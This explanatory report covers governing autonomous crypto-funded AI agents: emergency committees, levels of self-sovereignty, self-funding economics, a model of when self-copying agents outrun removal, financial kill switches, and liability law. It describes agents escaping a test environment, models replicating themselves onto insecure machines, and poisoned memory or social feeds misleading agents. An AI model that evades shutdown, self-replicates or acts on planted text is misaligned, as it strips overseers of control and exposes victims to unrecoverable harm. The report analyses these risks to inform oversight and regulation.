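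In September 2021, token holders of the lending service Compound approved an upgrade with a bug that gave away tokens, and the repair had to go through the same voting process. Aave, another lending service, handled a vulnerability better in November 2023 by pausing the affected markets first and leaving the recovery to later votes.

Many DAOs keep an emergency committee for this reason. Its members share control of a wallet with special powers, such as pausing a contract, cancelling an approved action or overturning a vote. Madhwal and colleagues argue that the risk depends on what the committee may do, how long its measures last and whether ordinary voters can reverse those measures or replace the members. For an agent, a committee that can freeze the wallet but can't spend from it seems like a sensible compromise. The committee would still need the server's operator to stop the agent from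 sending emails.

This arrangement gives a small group the power to stop the agent, much like the power a hosting company has now. In a DAO, the limits on that group can be public and token holders can vote to change them, but a hosting company can repair the model as well as freeze the money.

Neither arrangement gives a vote to the people an agent might harm. A supplier who loses money to a misbehaving agent probably holds none of its tokens. The token holders may profit from what the agent is doing, so they might reasonably vote against a safety measure that lowers its earnings.

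## Agents that no one can shut down

Emergency committees, hosting companies and owners are useful only if they can stop an agent when something goes wrong. Some developers want to build agents that nobody can stop, and companies that sell wallets for agents often suggest that a wallet is most of what such an agent needs. These companies say an agent with its own cryptocurrency can earn, spend and "survive" independently.

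Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet automates payments but does not make an agent more intelligent or harder to stop. More intelligent systems are often no harder to stop than simpler ones. A simple smart contract has no intelligence but is very hard to stop, while a leading model can work unsupervised for hours but stops when an administrator shuts down the server.

An agent that has escaped its limits can still be easy to stop. The essay *on the loose*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test environment and into Hugging Face's networks without any human knowing. The essay calls these agents rogue but not sovereign, because the model itself never left OpenAI's computers, which someone could have unplugged as a last resort.

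### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels on the way to a self-sovereign agent, which keeps itself running without a human sponsor.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks, using accounts and computers that a person pays for | Ending the program or cancelling its credentials |
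| 2. Self-funding | Earns at least what it costs to run | Shutting down the machine it runs on, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Starts copies on other machines and passes on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own strategies, tools and code | The same, but the agent adapts to countermeasures |

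The print shop's agent is at level 1 with or without a wallet, because the owner fills the wallet and pays for the electricity.

None of this requires an agent that is conscious or wants to be free. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the agent's goal, such as earning money, and that the agent can't change it. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to protect its funds and computing power, because it would fail without them. AI researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, and Allen and colleagues cite it as a reason to worry even about agents released for a harmless purpose.

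### Whether an agent can pay for itself

To reach level 2, an agent has to break even. Over a day, a week or any other period, its expected revenue *R* must at least equal its operating cost *C*:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*.

The cost includes use of the model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and whatever the agent wastes on failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, doubted that agents could do this reliably. They cited the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as game development and architectural design, at least as well as a professional. The best agent in their figures scored 2.5 per cent, but Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November.

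Suppose a client pays $100 for a job, but only if the work is good, and each attempt costs the agent $30 (both amounts are made up). At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the agent earns an average of $2.50 per attempt, which leaves a loss of $27.50. At 41.3 per cent, it earns $41.30, which leaves a profit of $11.30. The same agent can therefore go from a loss to a profit in a year without any change in prices.

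The index doesn't measure profit, though, and Claude's score came from a high-effort setting, which uses more computation. Agents in the index are also given a project, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, some of whom will want to know who they are hiring. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together. They also worry that a small early mistake in a long job can spoil everything that follows. Agents are improving quickly at long jobs too. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate from the evaluator METR that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every seven months. In November 2026, METR's own figure for the doubling time was 3.6 months.

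If these agents succeed, competition could also erase their profits. The essay in Hyperdimensional predicts that many agents will compete for the same online work and drive the price down to their running costs. In the example above, a drop in the price of a job from $100 to $70 would turn the profit into a small loss.

Real earnings so far are modest. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also mention a model, MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run under some settings. At that price, running the blogging agent for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 if it had no other costs.

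In September 2026 an agent that described itself as about 12 days old emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, to ask for paid work to fund its use of a model. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes hiring an agent of this kind. People had set up such agents on iLands, a service where agents can take commissions. Eight dollars would keep an agent running for eight hours at MiniMax's rate. The customer was paying partly out of curiosity, which will not last once everyone has received such an email.

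An agent may earn more from crime than from legal work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that adjusts its behaviour to maximise revenue could drift into spam or fraud, even if its developer didn't intend this. Training a model to avoid illegal work reduces the danger, but they don't expect training to eliminate it. An agent that can't support itself legally therefore won't necessarily run out of money.

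### Whether copies can start faster than people remove them

An agent that pays its bills still stops when someone shuts down its only machine. Level 3 requires copies, and according to Qu and colleagues, copying makes an agent persistent when new copies start faster than people take them down.

A standard birth and death model with hypothetical numbers illustrates this. Suppose each copy starts new copies at an average rate of 3 a week, and hosts remove copies at an average rate of 2 per copy per week, so a copy lasts half a week on average. Copying and removal happen at random, and what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others.

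Let *q* be the probability that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. The next event is a removal with probability 2/5, which ends the line, or a new copy with probability 3/5. In the latter case there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

*q* = 2/5 + (3/5) × *q*².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is the answer when copies start faster than they disappear. Two lines in three therefore die out even though the condition for persistence holds, usually because someone removes the first copy or two. With four copies at the start, all four lines have to die out, and the probability falls to (2/3)⁴, or about 0.20. With ten copies it is under 2 per cent. If copies disappear faster than they start, they always die out eventually, though this takes longer when there are many at the start.

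It is therefore important to catch such an agent early. A host that shuts down a single suspicious copy may eliminate the agent entirely, while doing the same a month later would have little effect.

Money also limits the rate of copying, so the two conditions are connected. If each copy earns $100 a week after expenses and starting another costs $200, each copy can pay for a new one only every two weeks. Hosts would then need to remove the average copy in less than two weeks, which is much easier than removing it within days.

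In practice, the copies would not be independent, which would usually make the line more fragile. If they all use one company's model, that company can stop them all at once. They might also share money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy can have its own wallet, which leaves the developer with no control and no income. All copies can use one wallet that the developer set up, which lets the developer stop them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy can keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus to the developer. They expect developers to begin with arrangements that pay them, so someone may well profit from early agents of this kind and be traced through the payments.

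### What replication tests have found

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it reviews point in opposite directions. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025. Allen and colleagues describe similarly mixed results from tests of that period. Models could make a working copy of themselves on the same machine and do many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves elsewhere, but they couldn't put all the steps together. They had particular trouble when a service asked them to verify their identity.

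*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in which models copied a complete working agent to other machines without human help, and some of the copies then did the same. The target machines were deliberately insecure. Among Anthropic's leading models, the success rate rose from 6 per cent for one released in May 2025 to 81 per cent for one released in February 2026. These models are hosted and have no access to their own parameters, so they copied an open-weight model instead. Among open-weight models copying themselves, the best succeeded 33 per cent of the time. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part, which made up more than half of the runs for some models.

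The test measured only half of the persistence condition, because nobody tried to remove the copies. The models were also told to replicate, so the test doesn't show whether they would try it unprompted. Even so, it is strong evidence that current models can replicate.

AI companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in deciding what to release. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but that the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. The timing of these changes is awkward, though the companies may have good reasons for them, such as believing that hacking ability is a better thing to measure.

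### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Two projects come up repeatedly as early examples of self-sovereign agents, and people were closely involved in both.

Truth Terminal, Andy Ayrey's chatbot on X, is often called the first AI to become a crypto millionaire. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) recounts how it asked the investor Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin. Its fans then launched a joke cryptocurrency, which reached a value of about $1 billion in late 2024. The agent ended up with tokens worth millions of dollars, far more than it needed to pay for a server.

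But the agent's money came from a gift and from speculators, not from work that anyone needed, and the agent didn't create the coin that made it rich. Ayrey also considered putting its assets into a charitable trust, with a board of trustees to guide its development. A creator who can plan who will hold an agent's money and who will supervise it still has a good deal of control over the agent.

Spore.fun's agents run on ElizaOS inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) on a network operated by the company Phala. Each agent starts by issuing its own token on the Solana blockchain, depends on that token's success, and can produce new agents. Spore.fun comes closer than Truth Terminal to the third level, though the new agents remain inside one experiment that people designed.

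The developers also set the server to stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. The token's traders thus decide whether the agent continues. This is a strange safety switch because it depends on an agent's popularity, not its conduct, so an agent that made its token holders rich by deceiving other people would keep running.

Spore.fun's agents were also easy to mislead. A developer told Hu and colleagues that attackers had filled an agent's X feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned the token. An agent that reads social media to earn money takes in text from strangers, which exposes it to the same kind of false memories that misled ElizaOS agents elsewhere.

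Qu and colleagues regard both projects as only partly self-sovereign and acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote. Most agents of this type get all their income from memecoins, so a change in one platform's rules could put them out of operation. Xia and colleagues, who sorted agent projects by autonomy and by how people come to trust them, likewise found few agents that fund their own operation through blockchain revenue.

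### Why anyone would want an agent they can't stop

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked on decentralised agents and analysed ten recorded talks. Almost all of these people were building or promoting such agents, so the study is good evidence of their motives but not of whether those motives are sound.

The main reason for building such agents was distrust of people. One interviewee said investors like an agent to hold its own keys because then nobody can suddenly sell off the tokens and disappear. Others wanted an agent that no single company could edit or censor, or one that would keep carrying out a policy after the people who wrote it had left.

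The wish to make a believable promise is the easiest motive to sympathise with. Suppose ten print shops pay into a common fund so that an agent can buy paper in bulk. Whoever holds the key to the fund could empty it. If the key exists only inside a TEE, and the shops can verify through the TEE which program is using it, none of them has to trust the others or the developer. One interviewee's company had built an agent this way, and even its developers couldn't get into the agent's email or X account.

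There is also a commercial motive. Qu and colleagues argue that agents already face suspended accounts and changing platform rules, and that an agent that depends on no single platform should earn more reliably. According to the Hyperdimensional essay, several people, some of them well funded, have said they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents for non-commercial reasons, either as performance art or because they believe that computation can never be unsafe.

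### What the creator gives up

A creator without the key can't fix the agent, even though they are the person best placed to do so. Suppose an email plants a false note in the memory of the ten shops' agent, giving a thief's address as the paper supplier's. With an ordinary agent, somebody would notice the missing paper and delete the note. But if the agent is sealed inside a TEE that works as intended, and nobody can change its memory, it will go on paying the thief every month until the fund is empty.

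Hu and colleagues call this a dilemma. A TEE has no off switch by default, and a developer who adds one keeps the control that the TEE was supposed to remove. Leaving it out protects users from a dishonest developer, but then no one can shut the agent down when its model makes a mistake or acts on false claims from strangers.

The dilemma is probably narrower than it sounds, because stopping an agent and spending its money are separate powers. The ten shops mainly want to know that nobody can take the fund, and they would still know this if any three of them could pause the agent but not move the money. If the smart contract also returned each shop's share after a long pause, the money wouldn't be stuck. One interviewee already offers something similar, with a choice of one key, several keys or a DAO's rules to control updates.

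Such a switch can't make an agent resistant to censorship, since a court or a criminal could pressure the people who hold it. Only users who need an agent to keep running against everyone's wishes, including those of its own users, have a reason to refuse any switch. They are a much smaller group than the people who don't want a founder to rob them.

### Who can still stop an agent

A TEE also sits in somebody's computer, which that person can turn off, so agents without an off switch still depend on outsiders. A blockchain game developer told Hu and colleagues in an interview that most agents today "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". An API is the connection through which one program uses another.

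Of the outsiders who can stop an agent, model providers may currently be the most effective. If the provider closes the account of an agent that runs on Claude or GPT, the agent stops working until it has another model. An open-weight model removes this dependence, but the agent then needs a machine powerful enough to run it. The strongest publicly available models are also closed, so an agent that switches to an open-weight one would probably earn less just when it has to pay for hardware.

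Hosts, the companies that rent out computers, can delete an agent's files and refuse to rent to it. Many ask for identification, which an agent doesn't have. On decentralised networks, many individuals rent out their hardware for cryptocurrency. Each of them can switch off their own machine, but an agent with money may find another. Hu and colleagues think that an agent on such a network could in principle run for as long as it can pay. Qu and colleagues suggest that hosts watch for unusual patterns of automated renting, which would raise the removal rate in the persistence condition.

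Stablecoin issuers have more direct power, because they can freeze an agent's money. Agents tend to use stablecoins for their predictable prices, and two of the main issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze the coins at a given address when sanctions require it, as Allen and colleagues point out. An agent can't pay its host with frozen coins. It could keep its savings in a currency that has no issuer, but such currencies swing widely in price. If an agent had saved enough for ten weeks and the currency fell by 54 per cent, as Solana's did during the collapse in agent tokens, the money would last less than five weeks.

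Financial regulation of cryptocurrency applies mostly at exchanges, where people convert it into ordinary money. An agent might never use an exchange if its customers and its host both deal in cryptocurrency. But the host has to pay for electricity, and few power companies accept stablecoins. A government could therefore put pressure on hosts when they convert their earnings, even if it couldn't identify the agent.

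### The case for financial control

Some regulators may find it attractive to control agents by cutting off their financial access, because much of the infrastructure already exists. Denton makes this case in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, which publishes employees' views and not the Bank's. Denton points out that payments are easy to measure and detect, and that they pass through a small number of large institutions that can refuse customers. Banks already do so to enforce sanctions and stop money laundering. Withdrawing financial access could serve as a "de facto kill switch" for an agent with no single machine to unplug.

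Denton lists several possible rules:

- People would have to register wallets that agents control.
- Payment companies would manage agents' connections to their systems more strictly.
- Agents' wallets would have limits on purpose, number of payments or amount.
- Institutions would flag unusual payments by agents and refer them to someone for review.
- Authorities would prepare in advance to cut off agents in high-risk situations.

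Human customers would keep their present freedoms, and a government could relax the rules if agents turned out to be harmless. This is an advantage over limits on training or publishing models, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Denton accepts that agents could use cryptocurrency to get around banks, but replies that most important economic activity still involves the regulated system, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop a few dominant exchanges and issuers. Stablecoins support this point, since the industry mostly pays its agents' bills in coins that two companies can freeze.

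Denton writes that AI systems without financial access can't act on a meaningful scale, but this argument is weaker for an agent that doesn't pay for what it uses. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's networks didn't need to buy anything, and the models that Air and colleagues tested copied themselves to machines they had not rented. An agent running on stolen computers has very low costs, so freezing its wallet may hardly slow it down. In that case, ordinary computer security matters more than financial rules.

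Registration also works only if somebody can tell agents from people. The Hyperdimensional essay proposes permanent identifiers, so that services can trace an agent to its owner or see that it has none. Authorities could then freeze the assets of self-sovereign agents that break the law and let the others trade. The essay opposes a complete ban, arguing that it would push even useful agents into crime, as prohibition did with the drug trade. This argument is more convincing for existing agents than for planned ones, because a ban would deter at least some of the well-funded people who openly discuss releasing them.

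An identification system would also burden people who have nothing to do with agents, because services that refuse unregistered agents may require human customers to prove that they are human. The essay's proposal is meant to preserve anonymous speech but would end anonymity for those who rent computing power on a large scale, which seems a reasonable place to draw the line.

### Fewer agents, but not none

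Qu and colleagues consider the objection that companies and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. They reply that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries, a wallet makes it less dependent on any one institution, and people with ideological or criminal motives may ignore the law.

They are probably right, but their own persistence condition makes this less alarming than it sounds. Controls don't have to stop every copy from starting. If banks, hosts and model providers together remove copies faster than those copies start new ones, every line of copies eventually dies out, and these agents exist only because people keep releasing more. Suppose people release one new agent a week, each copy starts 2 more a week, and removals run at 3 a week per copy. On average, one copy is then running at any time, or 1 ÷ (3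 − 2). Doubling the removal rate to 6 cuts the average to a quarter of a copy, or 1 ÷ (6 − 2), so prevalence is well worth reducing.

By the same formula, if hosts slowed their removals to 2.1 a week, the average would rise to ten copies, and below 2 a week the number would grow without limit. A modest improvement in agents' ability to copy themselves could have the same effect. Qu and colleagues add that even a few such agents could do a lot of damage, as early computer viruses did.

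It would also be hard to know when a line had ended. One developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said that it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good. The model above counts only running copies, not copies of the agent's files and key saved on an unused disk. Such a copy costs almost nothing to keep, and hosts would have nothing to detect.

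## Who answers for the harm

Shutting an agent down doesn't compensate anyone it has already harmed. Suppose a stranger takes over the print shop's agent by sending it an email, then uses it to send a forged invoice to a bakery, one of the shop's regular customers. The bakery pays $4,000 into the thief's account. The thief is the main culprit but will be hard to find, so the bakery looks for someone else to cover the loss.

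To recover its money, the bakery has to notice the loss, trace it to an agent, trace the agent to a person or company, persuade a court to hold them liable, and collect. The table also covers a self-sovereign agent that sells bookkeeping to small businesses and has started forging invoices because this earns more than honest work.

| Step | Hosted agent | Local agent | Self-sovereign agent |
|---|---|---|---|
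| Notice the harm | Bakery, shop or provider | Bakery or shop | Bakery |
| Trace it to an agent | Provider's logs | Logs on the shop's computer, if the owner kept them | Payments to its wallet; its logs may be sealed or gone |
| Trace the agent to a person | Customer account and billing details | The shop's name and address | Launcher, if hosting or payment records lead to one |
| Establish liability | Shop, provider or both | Shop, perhaps a software developer | Launcher, under largely untested law |
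| Collect | Shop's assets, perhaps a large company's | Shop's assets and insurance | The agent's wallet, if someone can freeze it |

A failure at any step leaves the bakery with nothing. If each of the five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time (a made-up figure), the bakery has about a 33 per cent chance of being paid (0.8⁵). If the chance of tracing the agent to a person falls to 5 per cent, the chance of being paid drops to 2 per cent. Perfect evidence of which agent did it would then raise that chance only to 2.6 per cent.

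### What the blockchain record adds

If the bakery pays in stablecoins, the blockchain keeps a lasting record of the amount, the time and both addresses. Investigators can follow the coins from address to address until they reach an exchange that has identified its customer.

The blockchain doesn't record who operated an agent or why it acted. The forged invoice doesn't appear there either, because it was an email.

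Evidence that AI was involved may not establish what caused the harm either. Xia and colleagues describe a $1.78 million loss at Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, caused by a misconfigured data feed. A label on a related code change indicated that someone had used an AI tool, but Moonwell's review didn't attribute the root cause to AI-generated code.

Investigators can sometimes connect anonymous activity to a person. A US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog. A mixer pools many people's coins so that outsiders can't match deposits with withdrawals. The court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

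Defendants still contest this link. At the trial of a consultant accused of stealing $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, the defence argued that prosecutors couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", as Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports. If an agent had made the transactions, such a defendant could also admit owning the computer and the wallet but deny giving the order.

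Identifying who moved money may not be enough to hold them responsible, because a complete record of the transfers doesn't establish that they broke the law. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of stealing $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds by exploiting automated trading programs. A judge acquitted them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The acquittal doesn't rule out a civil claim, which requires less proof.

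### Owners can't blame the agent

Courts generally treat software as a tool of the people who make or use it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed about fares. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, whether they are a small business or a company like OpenAI.

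The bakery would still have to show that the shop did something wrong, such as running the agent carelessly. Courts have had few chances to decide what reasonable care means when running an agent. An owner who left the sandbox off because that was the default has a better excuse than one who ignored a warning about a known flaw.

Developers can also face claims. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case in which a federal judge refused to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on whether the product was defective. A similar claim over a self-sovereign agent would be harder to prove, because an agent that has copied itself and changed its own code may behave quite differently from the program its developer released.

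Wu similarly argues that existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent, but not easily to anonymous developers whose agents run on decentralised infrastructure and deal with financial services around the world.

### Who needs a licence to move money

Financial regulation could help identify an agent's owner, because regulated companies have to know who their customers are. In the United States, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, requires money transmitters to register, keep records and report suspicious activity. LexBlog's *FinCEN Issues Guidance on Application of Regulations to Certain Business Models* (2019) explains that FinCEN's 2013 guidance exempts "users" of virtual currency from these rules but generally applies them to "administrators" and "exchangers". The print shop is a user because it pays for its own paper, whether the owner or the agent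 sends the payment.

FinCEN's 2019 guidance applies the same distinction to companies that provide wallets. *FinCEN issues guidance to synthesize regulatory framework for virtual currency* (2019), a summary by lawyers at Covington, gives four factors:

- who owns the value
- where it is stored
- whether the owner deals directly with the payment system
- whether the intermediary has total independent control over the value

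A company that stores customers' coins and moves them on request is a money transmitter. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory*, a company that only supplies a second key for a shared wallet is not, because it can't move the coins alone. So if the shop's owner keeps the key at home, no wallet company has a duty under these rules to know who the owner is.

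Automating a business that moves other people's money does not exempt it from FinCEN's rules. Brave New Coin's *Dapps and DEXs in FinCEN crosshairs* quotes the agency's guidance, which covers services that operate through "mechanical or software agents or agencies". FinCEN holds that when a decentralised application transmits money, the rules can apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. A self-sovereign agent that moved customers' money could therefore have a duty to register, but if it had no owner or operator, there might be nobody to penalise for its failure to do so.

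### Tornado Cash and the people behind unstoppable code

The mixer Tornado Cash is probably the best legal test so far of who answers for software that nobody can stop, though it involves no AI. Its core smart contracts are immutable, so even its developers can't change them.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 over money laundering. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority because immutable smart contracts aren't property that it can sanction, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). The Treasury removed the sanctions on 21 March 2025, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

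Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the developers. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, lists three charges against Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm: conspiracy to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate the law behind US sanctions. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the unlicensed business charge and couldn't agree on the other two. According to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), the business moved more than $1 billion in dirty money.

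The conviction isn't final. At a 2026 hearing on Storm's request for an acquittal, his lawyers argued that his work on a mixer that never took custody of users' coins was lawful, while prosecutors said he had profited from money laundering. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, signalled that she might not decide soon, according to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. Crypto Valley Journal reports that she was also considering dates in late 2026 for a retrial.

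The verdict is hard to reconcile with FinCEN's test, since Tornado Cash did not have total independent control over its users' coins. Failla had ruled before the trial that the criminal statute doesn't require such control. Later in August 2025, a senior Justice Department official said prosecutors would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers don't control users' assets. A later administration could reverse that policy. A bipartisan bill from February 2026 would protect developers by law. A broader cryptocurrency bill, the Clarity Act, passed the House in 2025, but the Senate failed to advance it in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

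The case suggests that giving up control of an agent wouldn't reliably protect the person who launched it. However, Storm's conviction concerns moving other people's money without a licence. Someone who launched a bookkeeping agent would more likely face a fraud charge, which requires intent. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent if the agent had started committing forgery without that person's knowledge.

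### Token holders as partners

A DAO's members may be personally liable for its debts without realizing it. Under American law, people who run a business together for profit without forming a company can be a general partnership, in which each partner is liable for the debts.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), customers sued after a developer fell for a phishing email and hackers stole about $55 million. A federal judge in California found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its governance tokens were partners. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another California judge let claims proceed against three investment firms that allegedly helped run the DAO, and dismissed the claims against a fourth. The US commodities regulator won a $643,542 penalty against Ooki DAO in 2023, when a court ruled that a DAO is a "person" under the relevant law.

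These rulings are weaker than they look because Sarcuni and Samuels were preliminary decisions that assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Ooki DAO never appeared in court to defend itself. Still, under their reasoning, the print shop's owner could in principle owe an entire judgment despite holding only a thousandth of the tokens and votes.

Wyoming lets DAOs register as legal entities that protect members from this liability. A victim can then usually claim only against the DAO's own assets, which are tiny for some agent projects.

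### European rules for open models and people who run agents

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on those who supply AI systems and on organisations that use them for high-risk purposes, such as assessing a person's credit. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity have no duties as users. The print shop's owner counts as a professional user, but paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so few specific duties apply. An owner who assembles an agent and puts it into service under the shop's name could also count as its provider, and would then have to make sure people who deal with it directly know it is an AI.

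Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare some of the technical documentation that the Act requires of others, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They then have to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power, which is far more than a print shop would use.

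Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't give the bakery a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. That leaves national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Companies can't use contract terms to escape this liability.

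Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier is not engaged in commercial activity. In principle, this covers software from a non-profit such as the OpenClaw Foundation. It is less clear that the exemption covers an open-weight model from a company like Alibaba, which may release the model to attract paying customers. A business that builds exempt software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in that software.

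The bakery can't claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If an agent deleted a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim. A business that pays a forged invoice suffers a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover, whether the agent was hosted or local.

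### American frontier laws stop at the developer

US state laws on frontier AI apply to companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

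These laws don't apply to the print shop's owner, a skill's author, a wallet maker or someone who launches an agent using another company's model. They don't compensate victims either. Under SB 53, for example, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which go to the state.

### Identifiers and deposits

One proposed remedy is to give each agent an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8126, a proposed Ethereum standard under which agents register themselves, go through several layers of verification and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. Zero-knowledge proofs keep the agents' private details hidden.

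An identifier mostly helps with agents whose owners are willing to register. It could also mislead investigators, because a hijacked agent still has its owner's valid identifier. If the identifier leads only to a wallet, the victim still doesn't know who owns the agent. Linking it to a verified person requires somebody to keep a database of those people, which could leak. A sensible compromise would be to seal the name until a court orders its release, though the owner then has to trust whoever holds it.

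Another proposal is to make agents put down a deposit, so that nobody has to track down a responsible person. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes agents as "legally identifiable business entities" that keep signed records of their actions and forfeit a stake if they break the rules. A "Judicial DAO" settles disputes. The stakes would be held in the NetX Foundation's own token, and Ruan works for the foundation. If many agents misbehaved at once and the token's price collapsed, the deposits would lose their value just when victims needed them.

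Deposits are also small compared with the harm an agent can do. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 deposit sends forged invoices to 50 businesses and each loses $4,000. The losses total $200,000, but the deposit covers only $100 per business. A $200,000 deposit would cover all the losses, but most small shops couldn't afford it.

Insurance solves this problem by sharing the cost. If one agent in 1,000 causes a $200,000 loss each year, a fair premium is $200 a year per agent, plus the insurer's expenses. But insurers need to know how often such losses occur, and nobody keeps these figures for local agents. Insurers also dislike risks that strike many customers at once, as a flaw in OpenClaw could. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so the shop's existing policy may not cover its agent.

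### Making the agent a legal person

Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality, much as the law treats a company as a person for some purposes. A victim could sue the agent, a court could fine it or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Legal personality would give courts the stable target they need, one that can hold assets and bear duties, without implying that the agent had human rights.

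They warn that full legal personality could become a "liability shield". Suppose someone launches 100 agents, each a separate legal person, and moves their profits to another wallet every week, leaving each agent with $500. A victim who loses $4,000 to one agent can collect at most $500, while the launcher keeps the profits. Companies can also shield their owners, but they have directors and registered addresses, and courts sometimes hold owners liable when they abuse that protection.

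Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping residual liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent, especially if required safeguards are missing. This is a better design, though it makes legal personality less useful. Victims can already sue the launcher if they can find them. Otherwise, legal personality helps only if the wallet contains money and somebody, such as a stablecoin issuer, can enforce an order against it.

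### Duties on hosts, wallet makers and launchers

Lawmakers could instead require hosts and wallet makers to identify customers, keep records or respond to reports of harm. These companies are fewer and easier to find than the agents they serve. A host's records could connect a self-sovereign agent to whoever first paid for its server.

Every honest customer would bear the cost, and the records would miss agents on home computers, which have no hosting company. Wallet makers are also poor candidates for some duties, because a company that never holds the key can't reverse a payment or freeze an account. It could still ship wallets for agents with a low spending limit on by default. Giving wallet makers more control over customers' money would make FinCEN more likely to treat them as money transmitters, and customers would lose the independence they bought the wallet for.

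The most direct remedy is to hold whoever launches an agent liable for the harm it causes, even if they can no longer control it. The common law already holds keepers of wild animals liable for the harm the animals cause, however careful the keepers were. Under this rule, launchers couldn't escape liability by discarding the key that controls the agent, and they would have a reason to keep an off switch.

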